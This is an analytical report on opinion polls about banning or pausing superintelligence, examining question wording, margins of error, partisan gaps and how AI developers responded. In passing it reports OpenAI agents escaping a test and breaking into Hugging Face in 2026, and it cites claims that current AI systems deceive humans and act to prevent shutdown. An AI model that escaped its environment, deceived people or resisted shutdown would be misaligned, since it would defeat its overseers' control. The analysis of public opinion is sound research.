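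This pattern looks more like a general unease about futuristic technology than a considered judgement on superintelligence. The survey also gave no definitions, so each respondent decided what "smarter than humans" meant. Many people would have been thinking of ChatGPT, which had appeared only months earlier.

### What Britons told YouGov

The British figure usually quoted is 73 percent, which ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes as the share who favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Someone who holds that view might accept slower development rather than want a ban. A smaller share, 60 percent, favoured prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans.

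That was the lowest of all the figures ControlAI published from the poll. British support mostly fell as the measures became stricter.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Monitoring large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Licensing | 71% |
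| Prohibiting AI that could recursively improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |

Even so, 60 percent support for the strictest item is substantial, and far higher than the share of UK parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's milder campaign statement.

In January 2025, 75 percent of respondents supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, which at the time would have sounded like a rule about future machines. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026, a law worded that way would have applied to existing models. It is unclear whether respondents would still support the rule if it meant withdrawing products they used.

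The poll is also nearly two years old. It predates Alex Sobel's bill and the incidents that made the subject prominent, so it can't show what Britons think of life sentences for developers or of the government's refusal to back a ban.

### What the 64 percent contains

The 2025 poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement on Superintelligence remains the most detailed of the seven. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, sorts respondents by whether they are "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. It classes 64 percent as "not bought in", 16 percent as "ambiguous" and 16 percent as "bought in".

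The 64 percent combines two answers. According to Transformer, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Almost half of the 64 percent therefore wanted a stricter ban than the conditional one the institute was promoting.

Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. It gave examples such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. It also told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

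The pollster also asked about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Seventeen percent would permanently rule it out and 40 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Nearly twice as many people would permanently rule out superhuman AI as expert-level AI, so the public seems to distinguish between them. But a majority would also prohibit or delay expert-level AI, which a ban limited to superintelligence would allow.

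Respondents found the reasons for and against developing superhuman AI about equally good. Sixty-seven percent called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent said the same of creating abundance. Sixty-six percent also called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and the same share said so of systems that become impossible to control. When respondents had to choose a policy, however, those who would wait or never proceed outnumbered the "bought in" group by four to one.

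About two thirds of them expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway, while 23 percent thought that governments or technical limits would prevent it.

### Whether the usual summary is fair

People often describe this poll as showing majority support for a ban until safety is shown, which is fair in one respect. Anyone who thinks nobody should ever build superhuman AI also opposes building it before it is known to be safe, so adding the 30 and 34 percent gives a sound estimate of how many people oppose building it before then. The total of 64 percent is a clear majority, far outside the 2.2-point margin of error.

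Calling this result support for a *ban* goes further than the question did, because respondents said when developers should proceed, not that a government should make it a crime to proceed sooner. Someone could believe that OpenAI should wait and still distrust any regulator with the power to make it wait. The answer also did not specify who would do the confirming, whereas the Future of Life Institute's summary refers to "scientific agreement", and the statement itself separately requires public buy-in.

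On a separate question that came closer to a legal measure, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The other 64 percent figure matches by coincidence, and the pause covered advanced AI in general rather than superintelligence specifically.

Support for the pause is hard to interpret because 73 percent of the same respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 percent must have supported both, although the two policies can't be in force at the same time. Some may have wanted a pause followed by regulation, as the Sanders–Casar bill proposes, and others probably approved of any policy that sounded careful.

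Nearly two thirds of American adults did not want anyone to develop superhuman AI before confirmation that it is safe and controllable. This includes 30 percent who never wanted it developed and 34 percent who would accept it under the right conditions. The headline of Hardin's press release, which says the poll "Shows Americans Don't Want It", fits only the 30 percent.

Five percent of respondents chose development "as quickly as possible", which the Future of Life Institute equates with support for the status quo. Another 11 percent chose normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of how companies work today. Counting both groups, 16 percent support something like the status quo. Tegmark's claim about 95 percent of Americans depends on leaving the 11 percent out of that count.

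Even 16 percent may be too low, because some people answered differently when the pollster asked them to rate approaches one at a time. Among the 15 percent of respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI, 39 percent supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone make up almost 6 percent of the sample, more than the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the low scorers rated heavy regulation highest, so their support for unrestricted development was not very firm.

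### What people know about AI

Among people who scored high on the quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent were in the group that would wait or never proceed, compared with 64 percent of moderate scorers and 49 percent of low scorers. This counts against the idea that people oppose superhuman AI only because they don't understand the technology.

People who were "bought in", however, were more likely to claim advanced or expert knowledge, to use AI daily and to work in technology. They may have overestimated their knowledge, or they may have learned things at work that the quiz did not cover.

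The quiz may also have favoured worried people. Two of its items were about whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half of respondents knew that current systems can do each of these things. Someone who follows news about the dangers of AI would score well on such items and would probably also be warier of superhuman AI, without one causing the other.

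### Two polls that mention a prohibition

The most direct test of a conditional prohibition came in February 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked voters to rate a statement almost identical to the superintelligence clause of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including the word "prohibited". Sixty-nine percent agreed, 9 percent disagreed and 24 percent were not sure. Respondents who agreed therefore accepted a prohibition explicitly, whereas in the 2025 poll this has to be inferred.

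Many respondents were unsure about the statement. Of the five statements about keeping humans in charge of AI, it had the least agreement and the most uncertainty.

| Principle | Agree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% | 13% |
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 14% |
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 83% | 14% |
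| AI must not be designed to self-replicate, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 18% |
| Superintelligence should be prohibited until the conditions are met | 69% | 24% |

The question did not define superintelligence, which may explain why almost a quarter of voters had no opinion. If most of them eventually decided against a ban, support would still be 69 percent, but opposition would grow from 9 percent to about a third. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) leads with the finding that more than eight in ten back human oversight. This is weak evidence of support for a ban, because most opponents of a ban would also endorse keeping control of AI.

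The unconditional principle against autonomous self-improvement was more popular than the conditional ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against self-improvement could draw on that support. However, some of the 76 percent who backed the principle may have been reacting mainly to its mention of weapons of mass destruction.

In September, Data for Progress polled likely voters on a permanent ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. This poll was the only one of the seven on a specific legislative proposal.

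The Data for Progress poll asked voters to accept or reject a temporary pause and the permanent ban as a single proposal, so it can't show how many supported the ban by itself. The sponsors also narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the two weeks between the poll's publication and the bill's introduction. The poll appeared the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so his warning probably had little influence on the answers.

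Opposition was 25 percent, compared with 9 percent in February. The questions were too different for this to show that opinion had hardened. The September proposal was permanent and included a pause on advanced AI, each of which gave people more to object to. The February scale also had "not sure" in the middle, where hesitant voters could easily choose it.

### Opposing a technology and stopping an industry

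Later that month, Bryson Gillette found that 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it. The similar figures suggest that fear of losing control is the main reason for the opposition, though they may not represent the same people.

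This question did not mention a ban either. A voter could oppose companies building superintelligence because she would prefer a government laboratory to build it, or could disapprove without wanting a law against it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll from the same month, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This appears to contradict majority support for a ban, but much of the difference arises because CBS News asked about AI development in general. People can want that to continue while opposing superintelligence, as many signatories of the 2025 statement do.

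The CBS result is a bigger problem for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, or for a ban enforced through low limits on computing power, like those Scher and colleagues propose.

Polls on milder measures find larger majorities. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies. When the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and other policies, more voters chose the standards every time. So majority support for a ban in a yes-or-no poll doesn't show that a ban is the public's first choice.

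### Party, sex and age

The Data for Progress poll, which gives the clearest breakdown by party, found that 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independent and third-party voters and 63 percent of Republicans supported the proposal. If each group made up about a third of the sample, each figure would have a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. In that case, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably real, but the gap between Democrats and independents could easily be due to chance.

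Remarkably, 63 percent of Republican voters support a proposal from Bernie Sanders that no Republican in Congress is known to support. But the poll doesn't show how much these voters care about it. If they choose candidates based on immigration or prices, a Republican member of Congress risks little by ignoring them and more by contradicting Trump.

The 2025 poll also found little difference by ideology among people who would wait or never proceed. The small groups on the other side were more partisan. Republicans made up 47 percent of the "bought in" group, and Democrats made up 44 percent of the "ambiguous" group.

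Democrats and Republicans differ more on other questions about AI. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey that summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both gaps are more than twice the nine-point gap in the Data for Progress poll.

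One possible reason is that a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising a Republican president. Supporting a future ban doesn't require that criticism. If this is right, the party gap on a ban could widen once voters learn that Trump opposes it and Sanders wrote it, because many people take cues from politicians they trust.

Women were warier than men in the 2025 poll. Bryson Gillette's report gives only the gender make-up of each response group. Women made up 55 percent of those who would wait or never proceed, and men made up 66 percent of those who were "bought in", meaning that they supported current development. If half the sample were women, about 70 percent of women and 58 percent of men would wait or never proceed, and about 11 percent of women and 21 percent of men would be "bought in".

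The findings on age are harder to explain. People aged 55 and over made up 45 percent of those who would wait or never proceed with superhuman AI, and the "bought in" group was unusually young. Yet in the Associated Press poll a year later, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. Young people may have become more worried in the meantime, or they may be more open to a distant superintelligence while worrying about what today's AI is doing to their first jobs. Annenberg found the most demand for regulation among the youngest and oldest people, with 74 percent of those under 30 and 70 percent of those 65 and over saying the government had done too little, compared with 64 percent of people aged 30 to 49.

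### Whether support has grown since 2023

The American results don show a trend, because no question in the table appears twice. In date order, they are 63 percent in 2023, 64 percent in 2025, and 69, 68 and 58 percent in 2026. Bryson Gillette ran both the 64 percent poll and the 58 percent poll, but in 2025 it asked adults when superhuman AI should be developed, and in 2026 it asked registered voters whether companies should build it.

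Differences between poll questions can produce larger gaps in a single year than we would expect from real changes in opinion over several years. AI Impacts compared 2023 polls on slowing AI down. Public First found that 33 percent wanted to slow development and 39 percent wanted to continue at about the same pace. Data for Progress found that 56 percent agreed with a message in favour of slowing, and the AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent preferred to slow down. Anyone could make support appear to rise or fall sharply by choosing one of these polls as the starting point.

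Polls about extinction show even more clearly that differences between surveys may not reflect changes in opinion. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 52 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 that found 37 percent concerned, and Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival in September 2026. Fear of extinction is very unlikely to have fallen by almost a third and then doubled.

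Questions about the speed of AI look more comparable, but the share of respondents who were unsure differs between polls. In the AIMS survey, 49 percent said that AI development was too fast and 19 percent were unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent and 16 percent for February 2026. The Associated Press poll found 64 percent in October, and almost everyone gave an opinion. Among people who took a position, the shares who said "too fast" were 60, 75 and 65 percent. Excluding unsure respondents therefore turns the apparent rise between February and October into a fall, so these polls are a poor guide to how opinion changed over the summer of 2026.

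Annenberg asked twice whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65 percent in February and March 2026 to 68 percent in June and July. With about 1,300 people in each wave, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Both waves ended before or during the month when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so they show little or nothing of its effect.

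Party differences over regulation may have grown. AI Impacts found similar support for regulation among Democrats and Republicans in the 2023 polls, whereas Annenberg found a 22-point gap in 2026. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence of a change. A growing gap would matter because a ban that became a Democratic cause would lose some of its current Republican support.

The best evidence of a real change comes from Quinnipiac. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That rise is too large to dismiss as chance, but the question was about people's day-to-day lives. Someone can expect AI to damage schools and jobs without having any view on superintelligence.

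## How question wording and survey design change the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked American voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, and 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21 percent chose the ban, though the institute described it in almost the same words both times. That 42-point drop is far larger than any difference between the polls taken on a ban from 2023 to 2026.

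### People who agree with everything

Some respondents agree with almost any statement, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. This bias could affect the Sentience Institute's finding that 63 percent support a ban. As *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) explains, respondents rated the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For slowing AI down, the survey also included an opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", so that the answers of someone who agreed with everything would partly cancel out, but it included no opposite statement for bans.

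Some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement probably didn't create the majority. If 10 of every 100 respondents would agree with anything, 53 of the other 90, or 59 percent, would still be supporters. That share would fall to half only if 26 of every 100 respondents agreed automatically.

The Future of Life Institute's survey of February 2026 gives a rough idea of how answers change when respondents see a counterargument. Eighty-three percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 4 percent disagreed. When voters also had to choose between a statement in favour of human control and one arguing that mandatory oversight slows progress, 77 percent chose control and 11 percent chose independence for AI. The statements differed slightly in content, but the counterargument seems to have raised opposition more than it reduced support.

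### Whether there is a middle option

A question that allows only support or opposition pushes undecided people to pick a side. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question with a neutral option and found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favour and 30 percent neutral. Opposition was still more than twice as common as support, but it was not a majority.

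The share of Americans who say they are worried about AI in general also depends on how the question is worded. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately and found that 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned. A campaigner could cite either 52 or 80 percent as the share who are worried.

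A Politico poll from September 2026 let respondents take neither side on a pause. Forty-eight percent favoured pausing development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The remaining 21 percent chose neither, so the pause led but fell short of a majority.

### The pull of "until proven safe"

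In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8 percent disagreed. With this wording, disagreeing seems to mean endorsing uncontrolled superhuman AI, which is hard to defend.

Someone who thinks control is impossible can agree with the statement, and so can someone who expects OpenAI to demonstrate control next year. The statement doesn't mention a law, and neither does the Future of Life Institute's 2025 question about superhuman AI.

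A randomised experiment suggests why a mention of safety matters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 768 members of the public imagined working for a technology company whose largest AI model they had come to believe was conscious. Opposition to the project was 34 percent in the version that did not mention safeguards, 60 percent in the version that said there were none, and 30 percent in the version that said there were some. The difference between 34 and 30 percent could easily be chance.

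People therefore seem to assume that a company has safeguards unless told otherwise. A question with the words "until proven safe" implies that superintelligence has not yet been proven safe, which may have a similar effect. However, the experiment was about conscious AI rather than a ban, and no known experiment has randomly varied the wording of a question about prohibiting superintelligence.

### Questions that already contain a warning

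Another of the AI Policy Institute's statements combines the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful with a call for Congress to ensure this risk is addressed. Eighty-four percent agreed. Voters who doubted the risk could express that only by rejecting the whole statement, which would make them appear to want Congress to ignore the risk.

The way a poll defines AI can also change the answer. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines, but the two polls also offered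 different answer options.

Superintelligence is hard to define neutrally because a system that outperforms everyone at nearly every mental task sounds dangerous to many people, even if the pollster doesn't mention any risks.

### Opinions formed on the spot

In a Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent of Americans said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, and only 14 percent said they knew a great deal. People who have never thought about superintelligence can still quickly answer a question about it, perhaps based on how they feel about technology companies. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions". They may be sincere, but one good counterargument could change them.

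Respondents who said they knew more about AI were more worried about it, as were those who scored higher on the quiz in the 2025 poll. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Asking the same people twice is one way to identify firm opinions. In summer 2026, Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 people it had surveyed in the winter. If a panel like this included a question about a ban, it would show how many supporters gave the same answer months later.

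### What voters chose when they had alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the best evidence on how a ban compares with other policies. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. The survey described three approaches and had voters choose between two at a time.

- **No regulation:** users are responsible for any illegal activity, and developers face no additional rules.
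- **Guardrails:** developers must build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building anything more powerful than existing systems is illegal "for the time being", until more research proves that such systems would be safe.

| Choice | All voters | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans |
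|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 14 | 82–7 | 77–9 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 19 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 13 | 64–26 | 69–18 |

Answers about local data centres also depended on the alternative offered. Fifty-seven percent of respondents would keep data centres out if the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but 38 percent would do so if the alternative included guardrails.

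The AI Policy Institute concludes that most voters want measures for safe deployment rather than an outright ban or no rules. In its view, support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight "framings". But the questions covered different policies, so some of the range must reflect what voters thought of each policy rather than the wording. For example, 59 percent supported national security testing, while 78 percent supported guardrails when the alternative was no regulation.

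The order of the options may also have affected the answers. B won in all six questions that labelled the choices A and B, and the published questionnaire does not indicate that the order varied. The institute says it used neutral ordering. Even if some voters favoured the last option they read, this is unlikely to explain a 45-point lead.

### How both majorities can be real

A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose guardrails over a ban and a ban over no regulation. She might well also say yes to a pollster who asked only about a ban, without contradicting her other answers.

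If the same people answered both questions about the ban, at least 42 percent of voters chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. They make up at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation.

In a September poll by Data for Progress, 68 percent of respondents supported the Sanders–Casar proposal for a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. They had no milder proposal to choose instead, which helps explain the result. Some may have assumed that the alternative was to do nothing.

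Polls on political advertising suggest that the effect extends beyond one institute. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 80 percent of Americans favoured prohibiting deepfakes in campaign advertisements. When Quinnipiac offered three policies on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 38 percent chose a ban, 45 percent mandatory disclosure and 11 percent no regulation. Quinnipiac's ban was broader, since it would also cover images that deceive nobody, but the disclosure option probably accounts for part of the difference.

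The June survey does not show whether voters would prefer guardrails to a ban on superintelligence. The ban it described was closer to a pause, because it would have stopped the next ordinary model. The guardrails were also meant to prevent AI from evading human control, which supporters of a prohibition say nobody knows how to do. A voter who shared that doubt might have chosen differently if the question had mentioned it.

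A government could require guardrails on current models and also ban superintelligence, but the survey did not offer that combination. A fairer test would have voters choose between guardrails alone and guardrails plus a ban on superintelligence.

### How much of the result could be chance

Pollsters usually report a margin of error at 95 percent confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people who are evenly divided, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). This formula gives about ±3.1 points for the AI Policy Institute's sample of 1,007 people, but the institute reports ±4.2.

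The difference comes mainly from weighting. If a sample includes too few people without a degree, the pollster gives each of them more weight, so a few unusual respondents among them can affect the total more. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

The *design effect* measures the loss of precision. It is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an *effective sample* of about 545, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people.

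| Poll | Respondents | Simple random margin | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 | 2.3 | 435 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | ±2.6 | ±3.3 | 1.6 | 880 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 545 |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | 1.67 | 790 |

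Annenberg publishes its design effect, and the others can be calculated from the reported margins of error. Bryson Gillette also weighted its 2025 sample, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), but its reported margin of ±2.2 percentage points is for an unweighted sample. A design effect of 1.85 would raise the margin to about ±3.0 points, and the 64 percent who would wait or never proceed would still be a clear majority.

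Results for each party are much less certain. The AI Policy Institute surveyed about 339 Republicans, but the design effect reduces the effective sample to roughly 183, which gives a margin of error of about ±7.2 points. The margin for Democrats is similar. When opinion is close to evenly divided, chance could plausibly explain a gap between the parties of less than about ten points.

In the institute's topline results, majorities of both parties chose a ban over no regulation, but the share was 73 percent among Democrats and 56 percent among Republicans. That 17-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance. The institute nevertheless calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest is 11 points, on export controls. A ban therefore seems to divide the parties more than guardrails do.

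If the Data for Progress poll had a similar design effect, its nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would barely exceed what chance could produce.

None of these margins includes errors from question wording. The AI Policy Institute also recruited respondents from panels that people choose to join, and the margins don't fully account for that. People who join may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by age or education can't correct.

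### What happens when respondents hear both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a proposal before asking what they think. Experts from each side review the material. In summer 2025, the program used this method to ask 1,202 adults about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control.

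Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage, while between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work towards the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from the 81 percent the programme had found in 2024. Support was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats.

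This is encouraging for supporters of a ban on superintelligence, because opponents of that ban also argue that it would help China. But a weapon that chooses whom to kill is easier to picture than a superintelligence and, unlike superintelligence, isn't expected to cure diseases. The programme also tested the treaty without offering a milder alternative, so its survey corrects for one-sided arguments but not for the effect that the AI Policy Institute found.

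Rethink Priorities also polled the public on a pause using different wording in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause and 19 to 23 percent opposition. Rethink Priorities' question included the view of technology leaders who disagreed with the letter, and it referred to "some" signatories where one YouGov version had mentioned more than 1,000. Of the 2,444 people Rethink Priorities surveyed, 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral.

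The counterargument may not have caused the fall, since one of YouGov's own versions included a statement of opposition and still found 60 percent support. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, also by YouGov, most respondents rejected each of five versions of the argument that America should build advanced AI before China does. Counterarguments therefore seem to reduce support for restricting AI less than offering a milder policy reduces support for a ban.

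### How much voters care

Americans consistently prefer safety to speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup finding that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Yet 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

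People can support a policy without it affecting how they vote. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72 percent of respondents said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

Worry has probably grown since then, but extinction still ranks below more familiar dangers. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent a high risk of many lost jobs, and a third a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A candidate campaigning on AI may therefore win more votes by talking about jobs than about superintelligence.

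About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and respondents could call every goal important. A question that forced them to pick the most important national issue would reveal more about their votes.

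Seventy-four percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis for that to happen. Another participant pointed out that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but that polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned.

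### Who paid for the polls

| Sponsor or pollster | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Agree or disagree with a conditional ban on superintelligence | 69–9 |
| AI Policy Institute | Guardrails or a ban on more powerful AI | 66–21 |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Safety rules or speed | 80–9 |
| Fox News | Careful or rapid development | About 80–20 |
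| Politico | Pause or continue | 48–31 |
| Associated Press and NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64–27–8 |

Three organisations that commissioned or ran polls each found a majority for the policy they favour. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign for a ban, and both paid for polls that found majority support for one. The AI Policy Institute began as an advocate of oversight to reduce catastrophic risks, according to its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. Its June survey, which it designed and ran itself, found that voters preferred oversight to a ban.

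In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and says the answers were similar. That is good evidence that the institute's panel was sound, but it can't show whether the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same wording. A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing which alternatives to include.

Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on American competitiveness in technology, so it had less reason to want the survey's finding that few people would trade safety rules for speed. News organisations and universities also find that most Americans want caution. But none of the independent results in the table is about superintelligence. The closest, Politico's question on a pause, found a plurality in favour, while the sponsored polls on a ban found majorities.

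## How frontier AI developers responded

No frontier developer has publicly supported a legal ban on superintelligence. But in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slowing AI development in some form, and in November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become. Both positions are closer to the campaigners' view than any these companies had taken when the Statement on Superintelligence appeared in October 2025.

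### Who signed and who stayed silent

| Company | Did its head sign the 2023 extinction statement? | Response to the October 2025 statement | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, Sam Altman | No direct reply known; an indirect one two weeks later | Movable limits on superintelligence, while building continues |
| Anthropic | Yes, Dario Amodei | No direct reply known | Pacing, backed by federal law; opposes a pause |
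| Google DeepMind | Yes, Demis Hassabis | No direct reply known | Hassabis supports pacing; no position on a ban known |
| Meta | No | No direct reply known | Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to police itself |
| xAI | Elon Musk had not signed at the launch, but two co-founders did | No direct reply known | Musk supports pacing but doubts that research will slow |
| Microsoft | No signature by Satya Nadella known; two senior colleagues signed | No direct reply known; an indirect one two weeks later | No company position on pacing or a ban known |

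The two xAI co-founders on the Center for AI Safety's list are Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, and Nadella's two colleagues are Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz.

The companies said little about the 2025 statement, as the third column shows. Max Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers, so they presumably knew about the statement and chose not to sign it. This is fair evidence that they did not want to commit themselves to that text, but not that they would reject every conditional prohibition. An executive might object to one phrase or follow a lawyer's advice to sign nothing.

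A company's silence towards journalists is harder to interpret. Declining to comment is a choice, although press offices often do it by habit. If no reporter asked, the silence is not evidence of the company's view. Writing that Google "refused to comment" on the statement would be wrong without a report that somebody had asked it.

### Indirect answers

OpenAI and Microsoft both set out their views on superintelligence on 6 November 2025, without presenting them as replies to the statement. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This resembles the statement's first condition, but the statement would forbid *developing* such a system, while OpenAI's wording would let a company build one without deploying it.

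The difference matters because an AI system can do damage before anyone releases it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI was still testing and had not released.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, promised a "humanist superintelligence" in his post. He meant very capable AI that works for people within set limits, often in a particular field such as medicine, and he rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Many signatories of the 2025 statement want much the same thing but wouldn't call it superintelligence, while Microsoft kept both the term and the ambition.

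Suleyman has come closer to endorsing a prohibition than any other senior industry figure. He endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a clause on a conditional ban, but his endorsement doesn't commit Microsoft, and he may have cared more about the other clauses.

In autumn 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, and several other nonprofits. The institute called this retaliation for its calls for AI oversight. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, wrote on X that the company had doubts about who was funding groups that had criticised its corporate restructuring. Musk had given the institute money years earlier, so OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. But a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit to answer and can discourage criticism, whatever the sender's motive.

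### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

The idea of limiting the speed of AI development predates the recent essays. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the annual growth of AI capability. It also proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

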